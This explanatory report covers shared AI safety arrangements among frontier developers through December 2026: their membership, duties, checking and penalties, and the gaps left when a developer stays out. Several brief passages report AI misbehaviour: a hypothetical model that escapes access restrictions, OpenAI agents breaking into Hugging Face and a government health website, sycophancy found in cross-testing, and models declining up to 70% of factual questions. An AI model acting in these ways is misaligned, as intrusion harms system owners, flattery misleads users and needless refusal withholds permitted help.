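# Shared AI safety arrangements among developers: who joins and what the rules require

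## What is a shared AI safety regime, and what do membership and rules mean in it?

A shared AI safety regime is a standing arrangement in which several companies that develop artificial intelligence accept common safety duties or share safety work. Some regimes do little more than pass on warnings. Others, which so far have mostly not been put into practice, would have rival companies hold back their most capable systems until they can show that the systems are safe. The members are usually frontier developers, which build models at or near the highest capability of the day, though each arrangement defines that group differently. The designers of a regime must decide who takes part and what the rules require of them.

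### Why safety among rivals is a shared problem

Suppose four companies, A, B, C and D, sell models of similar ability. One week before A is due to launch a new model, its testers find that the model sometimes gets around the restrictions on which computers it may access. They trace the fault to a training method they suspect all four companies use. A repair will take six weeks. A must decide whether to tell the others and whether to delay the launch.

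Suppose each unrepaired model has a 5% chance of causing a serious accident within the year, independently of the others. With all four on the market, the chance of at least one accident is about 18.5%. If A alone repairs its model, that falls to about 14.3%, so A bears the whole burden of its delay but removes less than a quarter of the risk. If A warns the others and all four make the repair, this particular risk disappears. But A cannot make them do it, and a rival that hears of the flaw may launch while A is busy with the repair.

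An accident at D would hurt A as well, even if A's model were sound, because the public may not care whose model it was. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares such an accident to the one at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania in 1979, and says that by avoiding an AI equivalent, developers could keep the public's trust and protect themselves against a new "AI winter", a period when money and interest leave the field. Every developer therefore has a reason to want safety across the industry, but much less reason to pay for it.

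*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how competition would drive a race to the bottom on safety. One company speeds up by spending less on safety, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's. The others then have a reason to cut their own safety spending. Once all have done so, they hold roughly the same places as before, but with riskier products. This is a collective action problem because all the companies would be better off if they all cooperated, but each believes it would gain by defecting. "Cooperating" here means only keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, so the companies can still compete over everything else.

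The argument assumes that being first is worth a good deal, which Askell and colleagues admit may be false. Companies that enter a market late often do well, since they can learn from the leader's mistakes and free-ride on its research. If AI is like that, A's six weeks hurt it less than it fears. They also suggest that drug companies, which care about speed too, have not raced to the bottom because regulation, liability, self-regulation and the market have together raised the minimum safety standard.

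They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely. In A's case, these are that A trusts the others to act on its warning, that all four gain a lot if they all make the repair, that all four suffer badly if nobody does, that A loses little if it waits and the others don't, and that the others gain little by launching in the meantime. In a close race, a six-week delay exposes A to a large loss and gives its rivals a strong incentive to launch. A rule that held all four launches until the repair was done would reduce both the risk to A and the incentive for its rivals.

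Companies have recently faced real versions of A's choice. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls this "a real competitive cost" and adds that the company increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs work to comparable standards. Anthropic then delayed the start of its next model's pretraining (the long first phase of building a model) from November 2026 to January 2027. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company did so to protect its models better against theft and to bring their behaviour closer to what it intends.

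So companies do sometimes bear the cost alone, and the collective action problem cannot fully explain what they do. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), offers one explanation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. He also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". His evidence is his own experience of hiring at a company that gains from a reputation for caution, so it shows that this pressure exists but not how strong it is. A delay of this kind also lasts only as long as the company chooses, and Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether to wait longer.

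### Five things developers can share

Shared regimes differ in what the members put in common:

- Information: members warn one another about flaws, attacks and accidents.
- Testing: members test each other's models, or let the same outsiders test them all.
- Standards and audits: members agree on how a careful developer works and have somebody check that they work that way.
- Limits on development: members agree not to train or release models beyond some point until they meet a safety condition.
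- Computing power: members pool the chips that training requires, or cap how many of them any one member may use.

Information sharing was among the first aims of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, according to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. Many arrangements fit more than one category. In November 2026 six governments and ten AI companies backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies promised early warnings, some independent testing, common technical standards and system shutdowns when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed in September 2026, falls mainly under standards and audits.

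Limits on development remain a proposal. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers commit not to cross shared thresholds until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. Such limits are a form of pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI progress so that safety work can catch up.

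Pooled computing power is rarer still. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a loosely related promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and start assisting it, if the rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter says "assisting", which might include lending chips, but that is a guess.

What a member gives up varies widely across these kinds of arrangement. To give a warning, A gives up some secrecy and a few hours of its engineers' time, but under a limit on development it may have to give up a product. Companies will probably join readily when they have little to give up, and ask hard questions when they have a lot to give up, above all whether their rivals will comply.

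### Membership

Membership in a shared AI safety regime can be voluntary or required by law. A voluntary scheme may still set conditions for entry. The Frontier Model Forum asks applicants for evidence that their safety reviews can delay or suspend a launch, and for at least three years of financial support, according to its *Membership* page. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that a government could require developers to carry insurance and so, in effect, force them into a common set of safety rules with the insurer at its centre.

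The members of each arrangement are on record, and they differ from one arrangement to the next. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Paris call and the White House Accord. Google and Meta signed the Accord but had not signed the Paris call when BetaKit reported on it. The Canadian developer Cohere and the French developer Mistral signed the Paris call but are not among the Accord's six companies.

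Judging how much danger a regime deals with requires knowing its coverage, not just its members' names. Coverage is the share of the relevant developers, or of the risk they create, that falls under the arrangement. If A, B and C join and D does not, coverage by headcount is 75%. If D's model has as many users as the other three developers' models combined, and risk is proportional to use, coverage by risk is 50%. Coverage by risk is lower still if D is also the least careful of the four.

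Even a regime that all four companies joined would have gaps. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a self-regulatory body (one that an industry runs for itself) can bind only its members. It cannot reach a provider that stays out, a business that runs a model on its own machines, or someone who retrains a model whose weights (the learned numbers that make it work) are public. The paper says voluntary governance therefore yields "a floor that binds only the signatories".

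### Rules

The rules of a regime have several parts, and the example of A's flaw shows why each is needed. Duties are what A owes the other members, such as warning them within three days and not launching before the flaw is repaired. Checking is how anyone finds out whether A did its duty. Someone also has to make decisions, such as whether the flaw is serious enough for the duties to apply. Penalties are what A suffers if it breaks the rules. Exit terms govern how A may leave, because its duties would bind it very little if it could resign on the morning of its launch. Amendment terms govern who may change the duties later.

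The White House Accord sets deadlines for its signers. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent committee of the board review compliance by that January date. This is a fair amount of checking, though each company hires its own auditor and the committee comes from its own board. Trump described the Accord as "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

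Developers had even more control under the voluntary commitments that preceded the Accord. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examined such commitments, including those that companies made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The developers had designed the commitments, defined the risks and chosen the criteria for judging themselves, and they could revise the terms on their own. No institution could force any of them to change, delay or withdraw a product.

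The stringency of a set of rules is how much they require beyond what a member would have done anyway. For example, a rule might require two weeks of testing for every new model. If developer A already tests for three weeks, it doesn't have to change anything, but if developer D tests for three days, it must add eleven more. Stringency therefore can't be judged from the text of the rules alone, because it also depends on what each member would otherwise do.

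Enforcement is how a regime finds breaches and penalizes them. Suppose an outside tester learns that D launched after three days, and the other members then withhold their warnings from D for a year. Without both the detection and the penalty, D would have little to fear from breaking the rule. BetaKit reported that it was not yet clear how anyone would enforce the Paris call.

### Free riding and adverse selection

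Free riding means benefiting from others' safety work without doing a share of it. D might stay out of the regime, shrink its own testing team and wait for A's warnings to become public. It would still benefit from any trust the careful companies had earned for the industry. Members can also free-ride, for example by attending every briefing but never reporting flaws in their own systems.

Adverse selection is a different problem, in which a programme with weak checks tends to attract members who care more about its good name than its duties. For example, a programme might give a safety seal to any company that signs a promise, with nobody checking whether the promise is kept. D, whose customers have begun to ask awkward questions, gains the most from the seal and intends to change the least. A gains little because its customers already trust it, and it may drop out once D's products carry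 the seal too.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) provides some loosely relevant evidence. It graded sixteen companies on how fully they had kept promises made in 2023 and 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, with none below 66%. The other ten averaged 40.7%, with none above 60%. All six members were among the seven companies that signed in the first round, so every later signer scored 60% or less.

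One would expect this pattern if latecomers had wanted the good reputation more than the duties, or if the promises fitted large model developers better than firms like Adobe or Palantir, which signed in the second round. Forum membership may also have improved conduct, since the Forum has published technical guidance meant partly to help companies keep such promises. Or good conduct may have led to membership, since the Forum screens its applicants. The scores are consistent with all of these explanations.

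### Why membership and rules pull on each other

A regime's rules affect who joins, so it is hard to settle the rules first and recruit members afterwards. Suppose that none of the four companies would otherwise test at all, and that their models are equally risky. Only A and B would accept a six-week testing rule, but all four would accept a two-week rule. If six weeks of testing catches 90% of serious flaws, the strict rule catches 45% of those across the industry, because it covers only half the companies. The mild rule is better if two weeks catches 60% of serious flaws, but worse if it catches only 30%. Knowing how many companies would join under each rule is therefore not enough to choose between them, because the choice also depends on how many more flaws the extra four weeks would catch.

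Strict rules can keep companies out both because they cost more to follow and because of who writes them. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reported in September that Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, had argued that the leading labs' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead by letting them set the standards for everyone else. Cohere later signed the Paris call, so it presumably did not object to common commitments as such.

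The opposite effect, in which rules are softened to win a signature, is harder to observe because the softened drafts rarely become public. Meta may be an example. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, arguing that each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Days later Meta signed the White House Accord, under which each company sets up its own controls and hires its own auditor. It is not known whether Meta would have signed an agreement with a common inspector.

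Strict rules can also attract members. OpenAI says it wants shared standards because they keep a more cautious developer from falling behind, and only a rule that binds that developer's rivals can do that. Lawfare describes a developer willing to halt work on its most lucrative products, provided its competitors verifiably do the same. A vague pledge without checks would be useless to such a company, however many others had signed it.

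A government can make membership depend less on the rules by making it compulsory, as the insurance proposal would. D then could not avoid a strict rule by staying out, but it might avoid it by moving to another country. Askell and colleagues note that AI companies can generally relocate easily, and countries may then compete to have the lighter rules. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch by early 2027 would not be able to compel developers to join. The three plan to start without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, so they would have to persuade other developers to join or offer them benefits for joining.

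## Which arrangements exist among AI developers, who is in them and what do they require?

By early December 2026, the largest AI developers had joined several overlapping arrangements and were planning or negotiating two more. They can be compared by who founded them, who belongs, who is missing, what members must do, who checks compliance, what the penalties are for a breach and how a member can leave. Most of the arrangements have no penalties and no exit terms.

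### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum listed six members in mid-2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The list did not include xAI, Mistral, Cohere or the Chinese developers. In July 2026, TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* described xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as the only major frontier lab outside the Forum. Musk has made xAI part of his rocket company SpaceX, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, so recent lists of AI companies often name SpaceX instead.

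An applicant to the Forum must meet three criteria. It must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must have a safety record, which means publicly acknowledging the risks of such models, publishing its guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks, having review processes that may delay or suspend a launch, and supporting outside evaluations and independent research. It must also commit to taking part in the Forum's work and helping to fund it for at least three years.

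The first criterion keeps the Forum small because a start-up without a frontier model can't join, however good its testing is. A company can meet the second with a review process that has never delayed anything, as long as the process could do so. The criteria apply at admission and include no later inspections or penalties for a member whose reviews lapse. The three-year funding promise is the closest thing to a rule about leaving.

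Members of the Frontier Model Forum mainly exchange information, which the Forum calls central to its mission and operations. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about exploitable flaws, threats from people trying to misuse or attack the models, and worrying new capabilities. Company A's discovery in the earlier example, a training method that lets models get around access restrictions, would count as an exploitable flaw. If A were a member, it would have a channel for warning five other companies. But the agreement covers only information, so it wouldn't stop any of the five from launching the next morning, and a developer outside the Forum wouldn't get the warning.

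### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Two sets of public promises came before the current arrangements. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. Their promises included testing models inside and outside the company before release, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights against theft, and helping users recognise AI-generated content.

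The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any on the market in mid-2023. This excluded GPT-4 and other existing models, but newer models soon passed the threshold. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on much the same issues came into force. No outside body checked whether the companies complied, and a company that broke a commitment risked only its reputation.

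The Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments arranged at a summit in May 2024, had more members and a more specific requirement. Sixteen companies signed at first, including xAI, Mistral, Cohere, Samsung, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Nvidia and a few others joined later. DeepSeek, whose models drew worldwide attention the following winter, was not among the original signers.

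Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. If it could not keep a model below that level, it would not develop or deploy it. On paper this promise limits development, which makes it stricter than anything in the Frontier Model Forum's criteria. But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same dangerous model without either breaking its promise.

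### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it is tied to a law. The EU's AI Act sets duties for every company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, and following the code is one way for a company to show that it meets them. Independent experts drew up the code for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is one of these.

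The list of signers that the Commission published in August 2025 had about two dozen names. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers were also missing from the list.

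The safety and security chapter is the most detailed set of duties that frontier developers have accepted as a group. Signers must keep a safety framework, assess a model's risks before it goes on the market, usually bring in independent evaluators, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The office also checks compliance.

Meta gained less by staying out of the code than it would have by staying out of the Forum, because it must still meet the Act's duties. It has to show that it does so by some other means, and can expect more questions from the AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model and, ultimately, take it off the European market. A signer could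 leave the code, but to escape the Act it would have to stop offering its models in Europe.

The list of signers doesn't reliably show which developers the European rules cover. xAI did not sign the chapters on transparency and copyright, neither of which deals with the risk of a dangerous model. Whether the omission matters depends on how xAI meets the Act's duties in those two areas without them.

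### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tried a much smaller arrangement, in which each ran its internal safety tests on the other's already released models with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Both published their results in August. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

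The tests found faults in both companies' models. Anthropic reported that o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with misuse. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. A company's own testers may miss faults like these because they design their tests around the faults they already know about.

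The exercise created no continuing obligations, and either company could have refused to repeat it. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking Anthropic's terms of service. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the cutoff was unrelated to the tests. It still showed that a developer can end a rival's access to its models whenever it chooses.

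A contract would make such access more dependable. In September 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement. Each would get access to the other's commercial models through an API (the interface software uses to send requests to a model) and look for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour. Neither would keep the data it collected, presumably to address the concern that a rival could use the tests to copy or improve on the model.

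The deal was not complete, and its terms could still change. As reported, it would cover only commercially available models. In the earlier example, A's testers found the flaw a week before launch. Under this contract, B's testers could test A's model only after its release, so they could still catch a flaw that A missed, but too late to prevent the release. The report also describes no duty to fix what the other company finds, so "legally binding" may apply to access and data but not to safety itself. The deal would not include Google, Meta, xAI or any other developer.

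### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The planned standards body is more ambitious than any of these, and its design has changed a lot since it was first proposed. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind and now its chair, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. According to TechCentral, the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 model about a month earlier had shown that the US government could switch off a leading model overnight.

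Hassabis proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates US brokers under government oversight. The US government would back it, and AI companies would pay for most of it. It would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in cyberattack and biology, and for deception and risky behaviour by AI agents. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

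Under the plan, developers would at first voluntarily hand over their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States, whatever their country of origin and whether or not their weights were published. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

Hassabis seems to have expected companies to join the first stage for prestige, since being tested by the body would show that a company matters. The second stage would deal with companies that did not join. He did not explain how a US body would get a Chinese developer to submit its models. A bar on deployment could keep those models off the US market, but it would do little about a model whose weights anyone can download from abroad.

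The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Hassabis as saying that the standards body would need substantial funds to attract first-rate staff and pay for the computing power for large-scale testing. With only a small public budget, it might have to trust the companies' own test results.

Within a day, the heads of Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed the plan, and Musk called it a good starting point for discussion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with its direction but wanted something stronger. In a June essay, he had argued for a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, with legal power to block unsafe models.

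Neither version has come about. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then proceeded without it. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that their talks began before Amodei's call for coordination on 12 September, and so before the public argument about slowing down. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together.

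The companies have tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. This role is narrower than the one Hassabis described, because the Authority apparently wouldn't test models itself. The larger loss is that, without a government behind it, the Authority has no way to reach his second stage, in which voluntary review would become a condition of sale.

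Most of the other terms are unsettled. The three organisers have not said who else may join, what obligations members would have, or what would happen to a member that broke the rules. Stan notes that nobody has set out the body's enforcement powers. The working group had considered well-known people for chief executive. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, has called the leading American labs a "cartel", an accusation covered in a later section with other antitrust questions.

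It is also unclear whether the Authority exists yet, but it had probably not launched by early December. One news aggregator stated in October that it had launched. The Information, whose reporters spoke to people familiar with the plan, had reported that the companies hoped to launch it at the end of 2026 or in early 2027. There is some indirect evidence for the later date. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), a report on a small technology site that relays the news outlet Semafor, states that the US government and six AI companies chose the Frontier Model Forum as their channel for safety matters on 3 December. That would be a slightly odd choice if a new standards body were already operating.

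### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and six company leaders signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. Its name follows an executive order of the same day, which directs the US government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* lists the six companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Musk for xAI.

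Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, are not on that list, and no developer from outside the United States is on it either. xAI and Nvidia, which mainly sells the chips that the others train on, did sign the Accord. If the Forum becomes the channel between the six signers and the government, these two will be communicating through a body that did not include them in its most recent membership list, from mid-2025.

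The Accord is one page long. Each company commits to four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into technical systems.
- An internal team that makes sure those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
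- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports of the internal team and the auditor and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. The concern about break-ins reflects events in the summer, when OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face.

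The layers resemble the way a bank checks its own accounts, and they exist because a team that wants to launch a product should not be the only judge of its safety. The auditor is the weak point, because the text leaves much about the role undefined. Mondaq, a legal commentary site, notes that it does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, how independent the auditor must be, what methods it should use, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. The Accord also names no agency to supervise compliance, sets no penalty, and prescribes no duty for the board committee when an auditor reports a serious problem.

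The promises had no deadlines for two months, until the government's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December to set some. The task force had adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. As described earlier, the internal team and the outside auditor are due by 31 December 2026 and the minimum standards by 31 January 2027, which is also the target date for the board committee's first review. By 31 December, each company is also to announce a process for putting internal controls in place, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Faisal also lists plans for handling cybersecurity and biosecurity risks among the items due by that date.

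The auditor is due a month before the minimum standards it would presumably use to judge the company. These deadlines may simply cover sensible first steps, since nobody can complete a serious audit in four weeks. But there is no deadline for finishing an audit or for having the full controls in operation, so a company could meet every deadline without an outsider having assessed a single model.

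The Standards Authority could fill one of the gaps, because its planned functions include certifying auditors. But if it opens in early 2027, the companies will have hired their auditors before anyone can certify them, and may be reluctant to replace them.

The Accord probably changes what some signers do much more than others. Two weeks before it, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators work within their companies, so the third layer may change little for them. It may change more for a signer that had made no such promise. Signers can currently leave the Accord without anyone's permission, but they accept that its steps may one day belong in "laws or regulations", which would make them legally binding.

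### Amodei's proposal and Meta's objection

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, called for slowing development across the industry, which none of the arrangements described so far would do. It sets out three steps. First, companies would take in embedded evaluators, who are outside testers with lasting, employee-like access to a developer's systems. The industry would then coordinate the pace of progress, and finally countries would cooperate with one another.

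Each step needs more participants than the one before. A single company can admit an embedded evaluator, and Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for the others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it. The second step, coordinating the pace, needs at least the companies that are close enough to overtake one another. One way to carry it out would be to use the shared thresholds that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November. The last step needs governments, especially China's. The Straits Times reported that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported the call for a slowdown. However, only the first step produced a definite commitment from more than one company.

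Meta objects to that second step. Zuckerberg wants each company to answer for its own products, and he suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. His point is fair, since OpenAI and Anthropic have also held models back on their own. But a company that delays a model by choice might not do so if a rival were a month from overtaking it, and Amodei's second step is meant for that situation.

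The Accord states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to Zuckerberg's position. Huang also signed it, two weeks after calling the warnings about AI's dangers irresponsible. The fact that two open sceptics signed suggests that they thought its duties would be easy to meet, although any of these companies would find it hard to refuse an invitation to sign next to the president.

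Meta's record elsewhere roughly fits a preference for writing its own rules. It joined the Frontier Model Forum and made the promises of 2023 and 2024, which let it write and judge its own safety rules, but refused the EU code, under which a regulator checks compliance. This is only limited evidence, because Meta gave legal reasons for refusing the code and other companies with the same preference signed it.

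### Looser groups

Some arrangements require so little that almost anyone can join. Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 with 37 founding members, including Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir, Siemens and Hugging Face, to build and share open-source security tools. Raj's *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them. The Alliance has more members than any other arrangement, but most are banks, software firms and other companies that do not train frontier models. Its work is useful and mainly helps people defend themselves against attacks, but it does not limit what a developer may release.

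On 4 December 2026 King Charles III hosted the launch of the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit conference organisation. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that the signers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. One principle is that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Another company could agree to that principle without changing anything it does. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that the principles are not meant to shape a future system of regulation.

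### Duties that do not depend on joining

Unlike the voluntary schemes, Illinois SB 315 covers every large developer by law. A statute can apply to Meta, xAI and Cohere without their agreeing with one another or with OpenAI. Who is covered depends on how the law defines "large" rather than on who joins, and smaller developers are left out.

Australia announced a similar approach for the whole country on 10 November 2026, partly in response to an OpenAI agent's intrusion into a government health website. Every frontier AI company that wants to operate there would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of its models, publish its safety framework and report incidents quickly to the government. A new regulator would enforce the rules with "significant penalties", according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier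 AI* (2026). Several of these duties resemble the Accord's, which has no such enforcer. The rules are still proposals, and the government has not published a draft law, a threshold for which companies would be covered, or a start date.

A company can also avoid a legal duty by leaving the market where it applies. Leaving Australia would cost a developer much less than leaving the United States or the European Union, so a developer may be more likely to stay and comply with the same rule in a larger market.

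### The arrangements compared, December 2026

The table covers arrangements that developers join or sign. Two of them, the cross-testing contract and the Standards Authority, were not yet operating. The Forum's members are listed as of mid-2025, and the EU code's signers as of August 2025.

| Arrangement | Founders | Members | Notable absentees | Main duties | Who checks | Penalty | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
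| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Founders, Amazon, Meta | xAI (now SpaceX), Mistral, Cohere, Chinese developers | Share safety information; join in and fund the Forum's work | The Forum, at admission | None stated | None stated; members promise three years' funding |
| White House commitments (2023) | US government and seven companies | 16 companies by 2024 | xAI, Mistral, Chinese developers | Test before release, protect weights, share information on risks | No outside body | None | Companies meant them to last until regulation took over |
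| Seoul commitments (2024) | UK and South Korea, with 16 companies | The 16 and a few later signers | DeepSeek | Publish a safety framework; stop if risks stay above the company's own threshold | Each company | None | None stated |
| EU code of practice (2025) | European Commission | About two dozen companies; xAI for one chapter only | Meta, large Chinese developers | Assess risks, use outside evaluators, report incidents | The EU's AI Office | Fines under the AI Act | A signer can leave the code but not the Act |
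| OpenAI–Anthropic cross-testing contract (in negotiation) | OpenAI, Anthropic | The same two | All other developers | Give access to commercial models; keep no test data | Each other | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Undecided | Undecided | Standards for testing and incident reports; certification of auditors | Probably certified auditors | Undecided | Undecided |
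| White House Accord (September 2026) | President Trump and six companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Cohere, Chinese developers | Four layers of control, with first deadlines in December and January | An auditor that each company hires; a committee of its own board | None | None stated |
| Paris call (November 2026) | Six governments and ten companies | Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere, Mistral and others | Google and Meta, when BetaKit reported | Early warnings, common standards, shutdowns when things go wrong | Some independent testing | No method of enforcement yet clear | None stated |

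## How much safety is lost when one major developer stays out?

How much safety is lost when one major developer stays out depends on what the others share or agree to do. If they share a method for finding faults in models, they can use it just as well without the absent developer. But if they agree not to train dangerous models, the absent developer can defeat the purpose of the agreement by training one.

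### Three ways that efforts combine

A public good is something everyone can enjoy whether or not they contributed to it. Economists usually treat the amount of a public good as the sum of everyone's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount equals the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule, it equals the largest.

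Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* explains the three rules using city walls. If the defence depends on the total strength of one wall, every builder's work adds to it. If attackers climb over at the lowest point, only the lowest stretch counts. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, one hard-working builder can protect everybody.

Suppose five developers each put in 10 units of safety effort, and then one cuts its effort to 2. The sum falls from 50 to 42, the minimum falls from 10 to 2, and the maximum stays at 10.

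A published safety method comes closest to the best-shot rule. If A finds a way to detect when a model is hiding something and publishes it, D can use the method without joining anything. Using a classification from the economist Scott Barrett, AI Impacts (2016) puts the technical problem of making very advanced AI safe in the same class as defence against asteroids, where one capable country can do the work for all. But D still has to spend time applying A's method, and A may not want to publish everything. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that some safety work also makes models more capable, so sharing it can spread abilities that its inventors would rather keep from others.

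The safety benefits of warnings, tests and audits mostly add up across developers. If D stays out of an information exchange, the members lose D's reports but keep one another's. If D refuses an audit, the auditors can still find faults at the other companies. The regime loses coverage of roughly D's share of the total risk, so coverage by risk is a fair measure of how well these arrangements work.

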